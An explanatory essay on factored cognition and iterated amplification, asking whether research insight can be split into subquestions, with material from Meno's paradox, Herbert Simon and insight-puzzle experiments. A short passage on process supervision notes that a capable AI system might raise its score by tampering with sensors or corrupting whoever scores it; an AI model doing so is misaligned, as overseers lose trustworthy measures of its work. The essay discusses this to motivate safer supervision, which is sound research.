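# Exploratory search, insight and the problem of knowing which subquestion to ask

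## What does it mean to split a problem into subquestions?

Factored cognition is a proposal for solving hard problems by dividing the thinking among many workers, each of whom sees a small part of the task for a short time and keeps no memory of it afterwards. A worker can be a person or a running copy of an AI system. The nonprofit Ought, which studied the proposal, hoped it would make advanced AI easier to supervise, because people can check small written steps more easily than a long stretch of private reasoning. The method requires a decomposition, which is a way of splitting the task into subquestions whose answers together give the task's answer. Schoolchildren learn one for arithmetic. People disagree about whether research, proof discovery and open-ended design have one, because the right subquestion in that kind of work may become visible only after long exploration or a sudden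 insight.

### Workers and trees

In 15 minutes with a computer, a person can look up facts, do some sums and weigh a few considerations. But someone new to physics cannot work out in that time what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry breaks spontaneously, to use the example from Ought's project outline, *Factored Cognition*. In the outline, this person then gets 100 assistants, who are fast copies of the same person, equally able and motivated. Each assistant has 15 minutes to work, and the answers come back immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the next level has 10,000 workers, and the whole group does about 2,500 hours of thinking, although nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes.

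Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought set out the working rules in a 2018 talk. Each question gets its own workspace, where a worker can write notes, ask subquestions or reply. Each subquestion goes to a different worker, in the same kind of workspace, and whoever asks it decides how much of a fixed budget it gets. Workers share only questions, answers and pointers. A pointer is a label that stands for a large piece of data, such as a novel. A worker can open it or pass it on unopened, so the group can answer a question about a book that no single worker has time to read. Since every workspace closes after about 15 minutes, no worker can build up knowledge over days or weeks that the others can't see.

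The product 351 × 5019 is the worked example in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The worker at the top does not multiply the two numbers. She asks other workers for two easier products and then for a sum:

- 351 × 5019
  - 300 × 5019 = 1,505,700
  - 50 × 5019 = 250,950
  - 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669

Multiplication distributes over addition, so 351 × 5019 can be split into 300 × 5019 + 50 × 5019 + 1 × 5019. Whoever receives 300 × 5019 can split it again by asking for 3 × 5019 and putting two zeros after the answer. Each step takes moments to check, and a person could check the addition without knowing what the numbers are for. The worker doesn't have to explore to find these subquestions, because the same split works for any number in place of 5019 and is known before any work begins.

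Ought builds up the method in stages. H is a worker with 15 minutes, and f(x, n) is a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls to H. The simplest procedure is f(x, n) = H(x), which solves only what one person can solve in 15 minutes. If each worker leaves notes for the next, n workers form a relay, which Ought also tried on programming puzzles. If each worker can instead call other workers, who can call others until the n calls run out, they form a tree like the one above.

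Without a limit on n, that tree becomes HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed as an ideal. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers each subquestion exactly as that person would with the machine's help. Nobody could build the endless tree, but it defines what a person would conclude with unlimited help from copies of themselves.

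With recursion and pointers, a tree of workers can run any algorithm, because each worker could carry out a single step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Stuhlmüller concluded that if the tree fails on some problem, the workers must have been unable to come up with the right program by putting short tasks together, since they could have run it.

### Amplification and distillation

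Even modest versions of the tree need too many workers. If every worker consults two others, each added level doubles the number of people at the bottom, and thirty levels would require more than a billion. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a way around this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They write H for a human expert, X for a machine-learning agent, and Amplify^H(X) for the team that H forms with several copies of X. In the first step, called amplification, the team answers a question over several rounds. In each round H thinks of a useful subquestion and X answers it, and at the end H composes the final answer. In the second step, called distillation, X learns to predict the team's answer directly, without the intermediate rounds. The improved X then joins H in a new team, which can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

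At first X answers at random, so H has to do everything. X learns to copy the few answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X's answers to handle questions that break into those pieces, and X learns to copy the new answers too. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a 2018 explainer by Ajeya Cotra, compares this cycle to the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. In that training, a neural network suggests moves, a slow tree search looks ahead from them to find better ones, and the network trains on the search's choices until it can predict them immediately. Amplification has no outside score like Go's wins and losses, and what counts as a good answer depends on how H splits the question and combines the replies.

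In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used programs rather than people to split five toy tasks into subquestions. One task was finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The agent trained with these subquestions learned almost as quickly as an agent trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, while the other agent needed tens of millions of examples. So this kind of training can work when someone supplies the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues said their results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

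OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) has to assume that people can split a task they couldn't do alone into smaller parts, and that they can do the smallest parts themselves. For example, a person who couldn't defend a large computer network single-handed can still see that the job consists of considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how these might interact. The same person can also tell whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. Training can therefore start with the small tasks and build up to larger ones.

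### Why supervisors want small steps

Developers train most AI systems on outcomes, by measuring the results of a system's actions and reinforcing whatever led to a high score. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives two reasons for wanting an alternative. For many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, the outcome arrives too late to learn from. And a sufficiently capable system may find it easier to raise its score by tampering with the sensors, or by corrupting the institution that does the scoring, than by doing the job. Ought proposes supervising the process instead. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space, although nobody had watched that happen before, because they understood the plan and the parts.

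A tree of subquestions offers a supervisor something similar. Anyone can open a workspace and read the question, the notes and the reply, and a harmful result could arise only through steps that people had endorsed. Stuhlmüller called this a much better starting point, but far from a guarantee of good behaviour. Steps that each look right can still add up to a mistake that no worker is in a position to see. Distillation adds another problem, because the trained agent reproduces the tree's answers but may reach them by a quite different route. The legible steps belong to the process that generated the training data, and the agent people end up using is again a neural network. Stuhlmüller thought checking the agent against the tree might require interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what happens inside such a network.

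Process supervision requires somebody to turn long tasks into short ones, which Ought describes as its fundamental problem. A system's designer might split the task in advance, or the system might split it while working: "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." But if choosing the split takes the same long, private thought as the task itself, the supervisor has gained very little.

### Searching and checking

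When nobody knows a good way to split a problem, people resort to search. A search space is the set of candidate solutions, or candidate steps, that a search could examine. The simplest example is the set of binary strings of length d. Each of the d places holds 0 or 1, so there are 2^d candidates, which is 64 for d = 6, just over a million for d = 20, and about 1.3 × 10^30 for d = 100. A computer that tried a billion strings a second would need about 40 trillion years to try all the strings of length 100.

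Search fits easily into a tree of subquestions. In another of Christiano and colleagues' toy tasks, for example, a worker must add up a function's values over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as 0??1??, where a question mark can be either digit. The worker fills the first gap with 0 and asks for that total, fills it with 1 and asks for that total, then adds the two. Any worker can find this split, and it is always correct. But it divides the work without reducing the total, so four gaps lead to 16 strings at the bottom of the tree, and a hundred gaps would lead to 2^100.

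Large searches usually become feasible with a heuristic, a fallible rule for deciding which part of the space to examine first. It changes the order of the candidates but not their number. Someone who has forgotten the code of a four-digit lock and starts with family birthdays is using one. There are 10,000 codes but at most 366 dates, so the search is short if the owner chose a date. Otherwise, trying birthdays wastes time. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly guides its tree search towards promising moves.

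A code for the lock is also much easier to check than to find, since testing one takes only a second or two. The same is true of timetables, delivery routes and mathematical proofs, as Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* when introducing the P versus NP problem. That problem, which dates from 1971, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers believe the answer is no. No one had proved this by late November 2026, although Anthropic and OpenAI had just released proofs of a central algebraic analogue, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing "warmup" for P versus NP.

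Checking takes the least effort in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can verify every step. All Lean proofs have to pass a small trusted program called the kernel, and Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that the developers recommend running independent checkers as well. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written, 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one checker accepted the whole exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and an independently written one took just under 28 minutes on 80. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*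 (2026).

People still have to read the statement that the computer checks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but it cannot detect that the statement differs from Fermat's.

A finished Lean proof is an extreme case of decomposition. The Riemann proof and the library material it draws on contain about 1.47 million declarations (definitions and proved statements), which a machine can go through one at a time. The checker confirms that the declarations fit together but doesn't help anyone think of them.

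### Halfway through a textbook

In his 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller treated multiplication as perhaps the easiest nontrivial case for factored cognition. He thought a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook was among the hardest. By then a student has normally spent weeks on the earlier chapters, worked through many simpler exercises, learned concepts and developed a feel for when to use them. Because of that preparation, the student may need only ten minutes to solve a problem that may be two lines long.

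A worker who opens the book at the same page has the two lines and fifteen minutes. She can ask what an unfamiliar word means, and the next worker can ask about the words in that definition, until the tree contains every definition the problem depends on. The student has those definitions too, but also has a sense of which earlier result the exercise resembles and which approaches tend to fail, and the book might not state either of these anywhere.

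Stuhlmüller suggested that the workers would have to replace this silent learning with something explicit. They might begin by translating the relevant chapters into detailed representations of meaning, so that later workers could ask whether one proposition implies another. He acknowledged that this resembled the symbolic AI of earlier decades, which had failed at much the same thing. The advantage he saw was that the tree could be exponentially large, because with distillation no one would have to run it in full. He said it was not entirely clear to him how to do the translation. Ought planned to test the approach on textbook problems and on puzzles that people give up on at night and suddenly solve in the shower the next morning. It wanted to know whether workers with 15 minutes each could match, on essentially all important tasks, one person who keeps working on a problem over time.

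## Why might nobody know in advance which subquestion to ask?

In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked Christiano whether amplification could reproduce insight, in which someone thinks about a problem for hours or years and a new solution suddenly comes to mind. An insight usually brings a new representation of the problem, a way of describing it that determines what counts as a step towards solving it. Dai guessed that before the solution appears, the brain builds and tests concepts for thinking about the problem, then uses them, along with heuristics learned over a lifetime, to guide a search through possible solutions. Because people can't observe themselves doing this, Dai didn't see how anyone could divide the work among others, and suggested that Ought include such problems in its experiments.

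Spelled out, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A useful split of a task follows the structure of its solution.
2. In research, people learn that structure by exploring the problem.
3. They explore with heuristics and concepts that they cannot put into words.
4. So a worker who has not done the exploring cannot pose the right subquestions, and nobody who has done it can explain how.

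### Answers without their workings

The first premise depends on what a subproblem is. A series of posts about factored cognition on the forum LessWrong compares solving a subproblem with thinking about the main problem for an hour. Both teach the thinker something new, but according to the series, the subproblem has a shorter answer, counting only the information that matters for the whole problem. A chess player who studies a position for an hour comes away with dozens of impressions that no one could summarise briefly. If she works out whether a particular bishop move is good, the answer may be "it's terrible", and she can use that without remembering the analysis behind it.

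Large software projects also depend on good decomposition. If an amateur can write 50 correct lines of code in an hour, 100 amateurs working 30 hours a week should finish a 900,000-line program in six weeks. The series guesses that this estimate is too low by a factor of at least 20, because every piece gets harder to write as the rest of the program grows. The estimate improves if the program divides into three parts that can each be written with very little knowledge of the others. Each team can then treat the other two parts as a short list of what they accept and return. Workers who exchange only short messages need a decomposition that hides complexity in this way.

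Whether a problem has such parts may not be visible from its statement. Take an exercise from a university course in linear algebra. T is any 7 × 7 matrix of real numbers, and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. A matrix is nilpotent if multiplying it by itself enough times gives all zeros. The task is to prove that T² + T + I is never nilpotent. One proof has four steps:

- Because 7 is odd, there is a nonzero vector v that T only stretches, so that Tv = λv for some real number λ.
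- Then (T² + T + I)v = (λ² + λ + 1)v.
- But λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which is always positive.
- So each application of T² + T + I multiplies v by the same positive number, and no number of applications gives zero.

Each step could go to a different worker. The first is a standard theorem, and someone who remembers school algebra can check the third without knowing what a matrix is. But whoever wrote this list already had the proof. The exercise doesn't mention stretched vectors. A worker who has only the statement might ask what "nilpotent" means, which helps a little, or spend time trying to find out what is special about 7, though any odd number would work.

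Some ways of splitting a problem don't require knowing in advance which subquestion to ask. For example, a search through binary strings can be divided by their first digit. These splits don't reduce the total work, though, and the first premise is only about splits that do.

### What explorers can't put into words

*Intuition*, a post in the series, supports the third premise with examples from ordinary thinking. People who catch a ball or picture a hammer get the result without seeing the computation. It argues that all thinking consists of steps like these, and that people speak of intuition when they can't explain a result afterwards. A mathematician may feel sure that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. The proof can't have caused the feeling, so other people might not learn how to have the next such feeling even by studying the proof closely. Mathematicians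 have confirmed most of the results that came to Srinivasa Ramanujan in flashes, but *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* doubts that explicit reasoning could have produced them.

This premise isn't enough to support the conclusion, however, because a worker is also a person, or a system trained to imitate one, and can use a heuristic without being able to state it. An experienced mathematician would bring her hunches to the workspace, and might think of stretched vectors within a minute because she has seen a hundred similar exercises. The argument therefore has to be about heuristics and concepts that people develop while exploring this particular problem, over a longer time than any worker gets. *Intuition* similarly argues that experts would give a tree of workers a respectable start, but that the tree couldn't add the kind of skill that takes years of examples to develop.

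### How much the argument could prove

The matrix exercise shows at least that finding a way to split a question into subquestions takes some search. If workers can do the searching, this is a minor problem for factored cognition.

A stronger conclusion is that finding the right way to split a question takes as much work as finding the solution. A tree of subquestions would then not make the solution easier to find, although its short steps might still help people check the result.

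An unlimited tree of workers could solve any problem whose solutions can be checked in small steps, by going through every possible text in order of length and testing each one. For these problems, the strongest conclusion, that no number of workers could find the split, is false if taken literally. Dai objected that the work required by this kind of search grows exponentially, which makes it useless in practice. Christiano and the researcher William Saunders replied that an agent could learn from small searches how to shorten larger ones. That leaves a weaker claim, that one person with years to think can solve some problems that no feasible number of short-lived workers could.

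### Meno's paradox

A much older argument, from Plato's dialogue *Meno* (about 380 BC), is that nobody can search for what they don't know. Socrates admits that he does not know at all what virtue is. Meno asks how he can look for it, what he will propose as the thing to look for, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma. People have no need to inquire into what they know, and they can't inquire into what they don't know, because they don't know what to inquire about. Plato's solution was that learning is remembering what the soul knew in earlier lives.

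The dilemma is weaker if a person can have beliefs about something without knowing it. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) points out that when Socrates speaks earlier in the dialogue of not knowing "at all", he doesn't mean that his mind is blank. Some true beliefs might be enough to start an inquiry.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued from the paradox that people must know important things they cannot put into words. If all knowledge could be stated clearly, he reasoned, nobody could recognise a problem or look for its solution, yet people do both. Rekveld's *more Meno* reproduces the passage, in which Polanyi says that to see a good problem is to sense a hidden connection that nobody has yet grasped. In an essay on the *logic of tacit inference*, he also wrote that no rules can account for how people find a good idea for starting an inquiry. This is very close to the point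 Dai made about heuristics about half a century later.

Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, answered that the Meno paradox goes away without any appeal to tacit knowledge. He gave an example but no general explanation. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, tried to supply one in a note first published in 1976 (Simon, 1977, *Discussion*). He rejected Polanyi's premise that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem.

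In Simon and Allen Newell's account, stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a generator that produces candidates. Solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. For the equation 7x + 4 = 3x + 24, the test is to replace x with a number and see whether the two sides are equal. A person can test any number this way without knowing which one will pass. A crude generator would try one number after another. A better one compares the equation with the form a solution must have, "x = a number", and removes the differences. It subtracts 3x from both sides to get 4x + 4 = 24, then subtracts 4 from both sides and divides by 4 to get x = 5. This passes the test because both sides of the original equation equal 39.

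Simon's reply works for problems like this one. It even shows where subquestions can come from, since the solver begins each step by asking what difference is left. But it deals better with Meno's last question, about recognising the answer, than with the one about what to propose. The matrix exercise has an excellent test, because Lean could check any proof, but the test doesn't lead a solver to look for a vector that T only stretches. Newell and Simon themselves regarded it as an open research question how a solver comes up with a suitable space of candidates and a generator for a new situation.

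### Problems without a settled test

Some problems don't have a test for solutions either. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what people usually expect of a well-structured problem. It has a definite test for solutions that a machine could apply. A single space contains the starting point, the goal and every state in between, with known moves between states. Everything the solver might learn fits into that space or another one set up in advance. Any predictions about the outside world are accurate, and all of this takes a practical amount of computation.

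In Simon's example, an architect sets out to design an original house after the client mentions a number of rooms and a budget. At the start, the architect has no definite way to tell whether a proposed house is a solution, and develops that test while designing the house. Nobody could list in advance every structure and material the architect might consider, and some relevant considerations turn up late and almost by accident.

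Simon considered even the search for a proof in formal logic partly ill structured, although a machine can check the result. A person may prove a theorem by reasoning about the logic from outside, or by using the proof of another theorem as a model. If the solver thinks of such resources only while working on the problem, nobody could have listed them beforehand. Simon even claimed that there are hardly any well-structured problems in the world, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised.

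Simon thought that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. But he and Newell argued that structuring can't be the only difficulty. If it were, a person given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one hard, since the structure would carry over to the others. That argument seems right for exercises and puzzles, but it applies less well to research, where the next problem often needs a structure of its own.

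Simon was optimistic about ill-structured problems because he thought people handle them by breaking them into parts as they go. An architect, for example, works on the heating, a fairly well-structured problem, until something in the half-finished design reminds her of a further requirement and the problem changes. This is difficult for a tree of workers because the reminders come from a large store of professional memory, and a worker has only a few minutes to recognise that something in it matters.

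An organisation can spread that memory across many people. Simon quoted a description from the 1920s of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and a deputy set out the speed, armour and guns they wanted, the naval constructors drew an approximate hull, and the engineers, gunnery experts, torpedo experts and others joined in as their subjects came up. About fourteen departments took part, each with a fairly well-defined job, although nobody had defined all the jobs at the start. Near the end, the requirements usually turned out to conflict, and the departments met to agree on compromises.

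This is good evidence that a group can work out how to divide a problem while solving it. But the departments were made up of permanent specialists who had designed ships before and talked to each other repeatedly. Simon also noted that solving the parts one by one tends to neglect how they affect each other, so a later decision may undo an earlier one without anyone noticing.

### Thousands of questions or a few dozen

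Simon's architect keeps switching between working on a part and changing the problem. The LessWrong series describes the same pattern in most thinking and gives it as the main reason to doubt HCH. A person working alone on a hard problem asks herself thousands of small questions, and each answer affects what she asks next. A worker at the top of an HCH tree also asks one question at a time and can learn from the replies, but her time runs out after perhaps a few dozen rounds.

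How much this matters depends on how much each answer helps. An answer may add a fraction c of what the person already understands, since people who understand a problem better ask better questions. If understanding starts at 1, it then grows to (1 + c)^t after t questions. The series presents this as more plausible than a fixed gain per answer. If every answer brought a person a tenth of the way to the solution, ten questions would be enough to solve any problem, but learning what "nilpotent" means doesn't bring anyone a tenth of the way to settling a famous conjecture.

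Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 10% for a worker who has time for 50 questions, so her understanding reaches 1.1^50, or about 117. A person thinking alone has to answer her own questions, so suppose she gains only a thousandth as much from each, making c 0.01%. She passes 117 after about 48,000 questions, which takes roughly 66 hours at five seconds a question. Her lead then keeps growing, because the worker ran out of time after 50 questions.

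Real progress is far more uneven, as the series acknowledges, and nobody has measured c. The model also assumes that a worker can't start from the understanding someone else has reached. Ought tried to make this possible with a relay of workers who left notes for each other. According to the series, such notes are likely to lose a lot because every idea has to be written down. While answering one question, a helper may discover that a different question matters more, but a worker who receives only the answer won't learn this. Letting workers return to the same helpers would reduce this loss, but it wouldn't give anyone more rounds.

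A worker can also ask a meta-level question, one about how to work on the problem, such as what to try next. The series's author doubts that this solves the difficulty, because the best next question depends on what the worker learned from earlier answers, and the worker would first have to explain all of that to the helper. The author gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to get a tree of people, each new to the subject and working for at most 30 minutes, to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook. Before writing the series, the author would have said 50 to 60%.

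## What happens in the mind when an insight comes?

In Dai's objection, insight results from mental work that people can't observe in themselves. Psychologists disagree about what this work is. On the "business as usual" account, insight comes from an ordinary search, but one that covers both possible moves and ways of describing the problem. On the "special process" account, the new description comes from a process that people don't use in step-by-step problem solving and can't start at will.

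A search can be divided into questions, such as "How else could we describe this?", but nobody can assign a worker a flash of understanding. Factored cognition could still work even if insight is a special process. People solve many laboratory insight puzzles within minutes, so a worker with a quarter of an hour could have the insight alone. Insight would be an obstacle only if the process took much longer or required one person to stay with the problem.

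### A chessboard with two corners missing

A chessboard has 64 squares, and a domino covers two neighbouring squares. Someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corner squares, leaving 62. Can 31 dominoes cover them?

Most people start by placing dominoes, and every attempt leaves some squares uncovered. This doesn't show that the next attempt will fail too. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon (1990), in *In Search of Insight*, reported that a computer program needed 758,148 domino placements to establish in this way that no covering exists. The colours of the squares give a much shorter proof:

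- Neighbouring squares have different colours, so a domino always covers one black square and one white one. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 of each.
- Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour. If both missing corners are white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain, so no covering is possible.

Anyone who thinks of the colours can split the puzzle into easy questions. Which colours does a domino cover? What colour were the missing corners? How many squares of each colour are left? But someone wondering where to put the next domino has no reason to ask them.

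The computer scientist Shmuel Winograd found a proof that doesn't use colour. The top row has seven squares. Dominoes lying along the row cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the second row. That row has eight squares, with an odd number of them already covered, so an odd number of dominoes must again stick down into the next row. The same holds at all seven boundaries between rows, and seven odd numbers add up to an odd number of vertical dominoes. The same argument applied to the columns gives an odd number of horizontal dominoes. The total must then be even, but the board needs 31 dominoes, which is odd. This proof also breaks into easy steps, and they have almost nothing in common with the steps of the colour proof.

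Kaplan and Simon gave people one of four versions of the board, with squares that were blank, coloured in the usual way, labelled "black" and "pink", or labelled "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank one. The experimenters gave hints to anyone who seemed stuck, and the bread-and-butter group needed about one hint on average, compared with just over three for the blank group. The other two groups fell in between. The words probably helped because bread and butter are obviously different things that belong together, like the two squares under a domino.

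Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a representation of a problem much as they search for a move. There are far too many representations to try, so people need heuristics, and the most important one was to notice what stays constant across failed attempts. For example, when 30 dominoes are on the board, the two squares left over always have the same colour, and a person who notices this is close to asking why.

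Some of that noticing could be divided among workers. Suppose someone removes one corner from a blank 4-by-4 board and asks each of 15 workers to remove a different second square and try to cover the rest with dominoes. Eight workers will succeed and seven will find it impossible, because a covering exists exactly when the two missing squares would have different colours on a chequerboard. If the person marks the eight successful squares on a single board, the marks form a chequered pattern. The workers need no insight to produce it, although somebody has to think of running the experiment and then see what the pattern means.

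How sudden a solution feels also depends on who is solving the puzzle. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess players solved a chess puzzle faster than other people and felt more certain of the answer, but they felt less surprise and pleasure. On a puzzle about eight coins, where knowing chess is no help, the two groups performed alike and had equally strong "aha" experiences. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* suggests that chess players are less surprised by the solution to a chess puzzle because they can better predict what it will look like. A tree could therefore give the same question to workers with different backgrounds, in the hope that one finds the useful description obvious.

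### Feeling close to a solution

People can often tell that they are making progress on an algebra exercise. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether they can do the same with insight problems. Every 15 seconds, participants marked how near they felt to a solution on a line running from "cold" to "hot". In one experiment, 26 volunteers worked on five insight puzzles and five puzzles that people usually solve in steps, such as moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. In a second, 73 students worked on insight puzzles and textbook algebra exercises, though some were left out of the analysis because they solved too few or too many problems.

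During the last minute before a correct answer, the ratings for algebra rose gradually, while those for insight puzzles hardly rose. This difference had many exceptions. On a scale where 1 means that every stepwise problem showed a steeper rise than every insight problem, and 0 means no relation, the averages were between 0.23 and 0.35. In an earlier study by Metcalfe, ratings rose by no more than one point out of ten before the answer came in 78% of the puzzles and anagrams that people solved correctly. Before wrong answers, the ratings tended to rise more steadily.

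The students were also poor at predicting which insight puzzles they would solve. Before starting, each student ranked five problems from most to least promising. The rankings had a correlation of 0.40 with success in algebra but only 0.08 with success on the insight puzzles, which is no better than guessing. The students expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles and solved 34%. In algebra, they expected to solve 73% and solved 55%. Ranking the insight puzzles by how often the other students had solved them predicted success much better, with a correlation of 0.77.

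If workers in a tree report how close they feel to an answer, favoring the most hopeful could cut off someone who is about to succeed and give more time to someone heading for a wrong answer. Success rates from other workers would be a better guide, but they are only available for problems that many people have already tried. On a new research problem, it may be safer to set the time in advance and ignore the reports.

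Asking workers to describe their thinking in more detail could make insight less likely. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found in 1993 that thinking aloud made people less successful at insight problems but not at other kinds of problem. Workers in a tree have to write down their questions and answers, but they could be allowed to think silently in between. A supervisor would then see less of how they reached an answer.

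Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed using flat ratings to define insight, since researchers had no agreed way of deciding which puzzles required it. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016) reports a later experiment in which 51 people tried to work out how magic tricks were done and said which solutions had come to them by insight. Their ratings of closeness were no flatter for those solutions than for the others. This makes the definition harder to accept, because flat ratings may have more to do with the type of puzzle than with the feeling of insight.

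### Matchstick arithmetic

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed the theory of representational change to explain why people get stuck on puzzles they are able to solve. In his account, past experience suggests a way of seeing the problem, or representation, and with it a set of possible solutions. If none of these works, the person reaches an impasse. A new representation brings other knowledge to mind, and if only a few steps then remain, the person finishes quickly.

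In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) described two ways a person's representation of a problem can change. People can drop a constraint that the problem never imposed. Someone facing a locked door in an emergency, for example, may look for an axe instead of the key once they accept damaging the door. People can also break up a chunk, a familiar pattern they see as a single thing. Knoblich and colleagues thought that both changes happen involuntarily, in response to repeated failure.

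Knoblich and colleagues tested the theory with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The task is to make each equation true by moving one stick. People who have learned arithmetic know that they can't change a number at will, and they are even less likely to think of changing a plus sign. They also expect an equation to describe a calculation, so III = III = III hardly seems like an equation. Knoblich and colleagues predicted that constraints affecting more of the equation would be harder to drop. They also predicted that an X, whose slanted sticks mean nothing separately, would be harder to take apart than a VII, which contains smaller numerals.

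Twenty students from the University of Hamburg had up to five minutes for each puzzle. They then attempted a second set that required the same kinds of move. In these median times, an unsolved puzzle counts as 300 seconds:

| Necessary move | Example | Solution | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one numeral to another | VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | 40 s | 33 s |
| From the plus sign to a numeral | I = II + II | I = III − II | 155 s | 38 s |
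| Turning a plus sign into an equals sign | III = III + III | III = III = III | 300 s | 10 s |
| Turning an X into a V | XI = III + III | VI = III + III | 140 s | 42 s |

The order in the first set matched the predictions, and 38 people in Munich later showed almost the same pattern with different equations. This supports the theory well, because it ranked the puzzles before anyone tried them and because every solution takes only one move, so the puzzles differ in how hard that move is to think of.

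These matchstick puzzles would not be hard for someone who saw only individual sticks. III = III + III consists of 13 matchsticks, each of which can go to only a few places, so a handful of workers could try every move. Once a person describes the puzzle at this level, ordinary search is enough. The theory explains why people don't start at this level, but not how they could choose the right level of detail when no one knows what a problem's pieces are.

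The second set shows how easily people can pass on an insight. More than half the students had failed to turn the plus sign into an equals sign within five minutes, and the experimenters then told them the solution. When a similar equation appeared in the second set, the median solution time was ten seconds. One worked example had been enough, and a worker could fit an example like that into a short reply to another worker.

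An example helps less when people don't know it applies. The textbook chapter *Problem Solving* describes an experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays that would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. Ten per cent of people found it unaided, 30% found it after reading a story about a general who divides an army among several roads to attack a fortress, and 75% found it once the experimenters told them to use the story. Even if a tree stored every useful idea, someone would still have to notice which one was relevant.

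### After a break

Psychologists call the benefit of taking a break from a problem incubation, as when someone solves a puzzle in the shower. Sio and Ormerod (2009) combined 117 studies in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* and found a modest average benefit, which was larger for tasks that require many ideas than for insight puzzles.

One explanation for why breaks help is that people forget the unhelpful ideas they were stuck on. If so, a tree of workers gets this benefit without waiting, since a new worker has no failed attempts to forget. Another explanation is that the mind keeps working on the problem during the break. Workers who leave for good after 15 minutes would lose the results of that work unless they had time to finish it.

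Even if forgetting helps, notes from earlier workers could bring back the unhelpful ideas. *Problem Solving* also describes a study in which people drew imaginary alien creatures. Those who had seen examples with four legs, antennae and a tail tended to include the same features, even when asked to make their drawings as different as possible from the examples. A relay of workers might therefore do better if some received the problem without notes.

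### How often sudden solutions are right

Salvi and colleagues (2016), in *Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often Than Analytic Solutions*, found the same result in four experiments with verbal and visual puzzles. They suggested that people sometimes guess when they run out of time during deliberate reasoning, whereas an insight arrives as a complete answer or not at all. In the magic-trick experiment, solutions that people attributed to insight were also more often correct. But people's confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct answer for these solutions than for others, and they were more likely to choose a wrong answer again in a later test if they had attributed it to insight. Experiments with matchstick puzzles have not always found that sudden solutions are more accurate.

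For a supervisor, this means that a sudden idea is worth pursuing but still needs to be checked. Telling people that they are wrong doesn't always help them find the right answer. Suppose water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days. Many people say they covered half of it on day 30, but the answer is day 59. *Problem Solving* reports that when Dominowski and Dallob told people that their answers to puzzles like this were wrong, people went on to find the right answer in only about a third of cases. In the other cases, they might have needed a different way of looking at the puzzle, which being told they are wrong does not provide.

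### Is insight just search?

Some computer models find "insightful" solutions with no special mechanism for insight. In *AHA!*, Kaplan (1988) built one for the puzzle of fixing a candle to a wall with matches and a box of tacks. The answer is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. In the model, linked units represent the objects, their possible uses and ideas such as "attach the box with tacks". Activity spreads between the units, and the model tries the most active idea next. If that idea fails, Kaplan suppresses it and the network settles on another.

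The model reached a usable idea on its fourth attempt when the input described the box and the tacks as separate objects, but needed ten attempts when it described them as one. With even more emphasis on the tacks, the model could generate no more ideas after 11 attempts. People showed the same order of difficulty in an experiment with labelled pictures. Everyone solved the puzzle when every object had a label, compared with 85% when no object had one and 77% when the only label was "tacks".

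The model shows that spreading activity and a simple test can produce a sudden change of approach. It doesn't show where new concepts come from, because Kaplan had already put every possible combination of objects and actions into the network, and the difficulty was in reaching the right one. That may be true of many insights, but probably not of one that depends on a concept nobody has yet formed.

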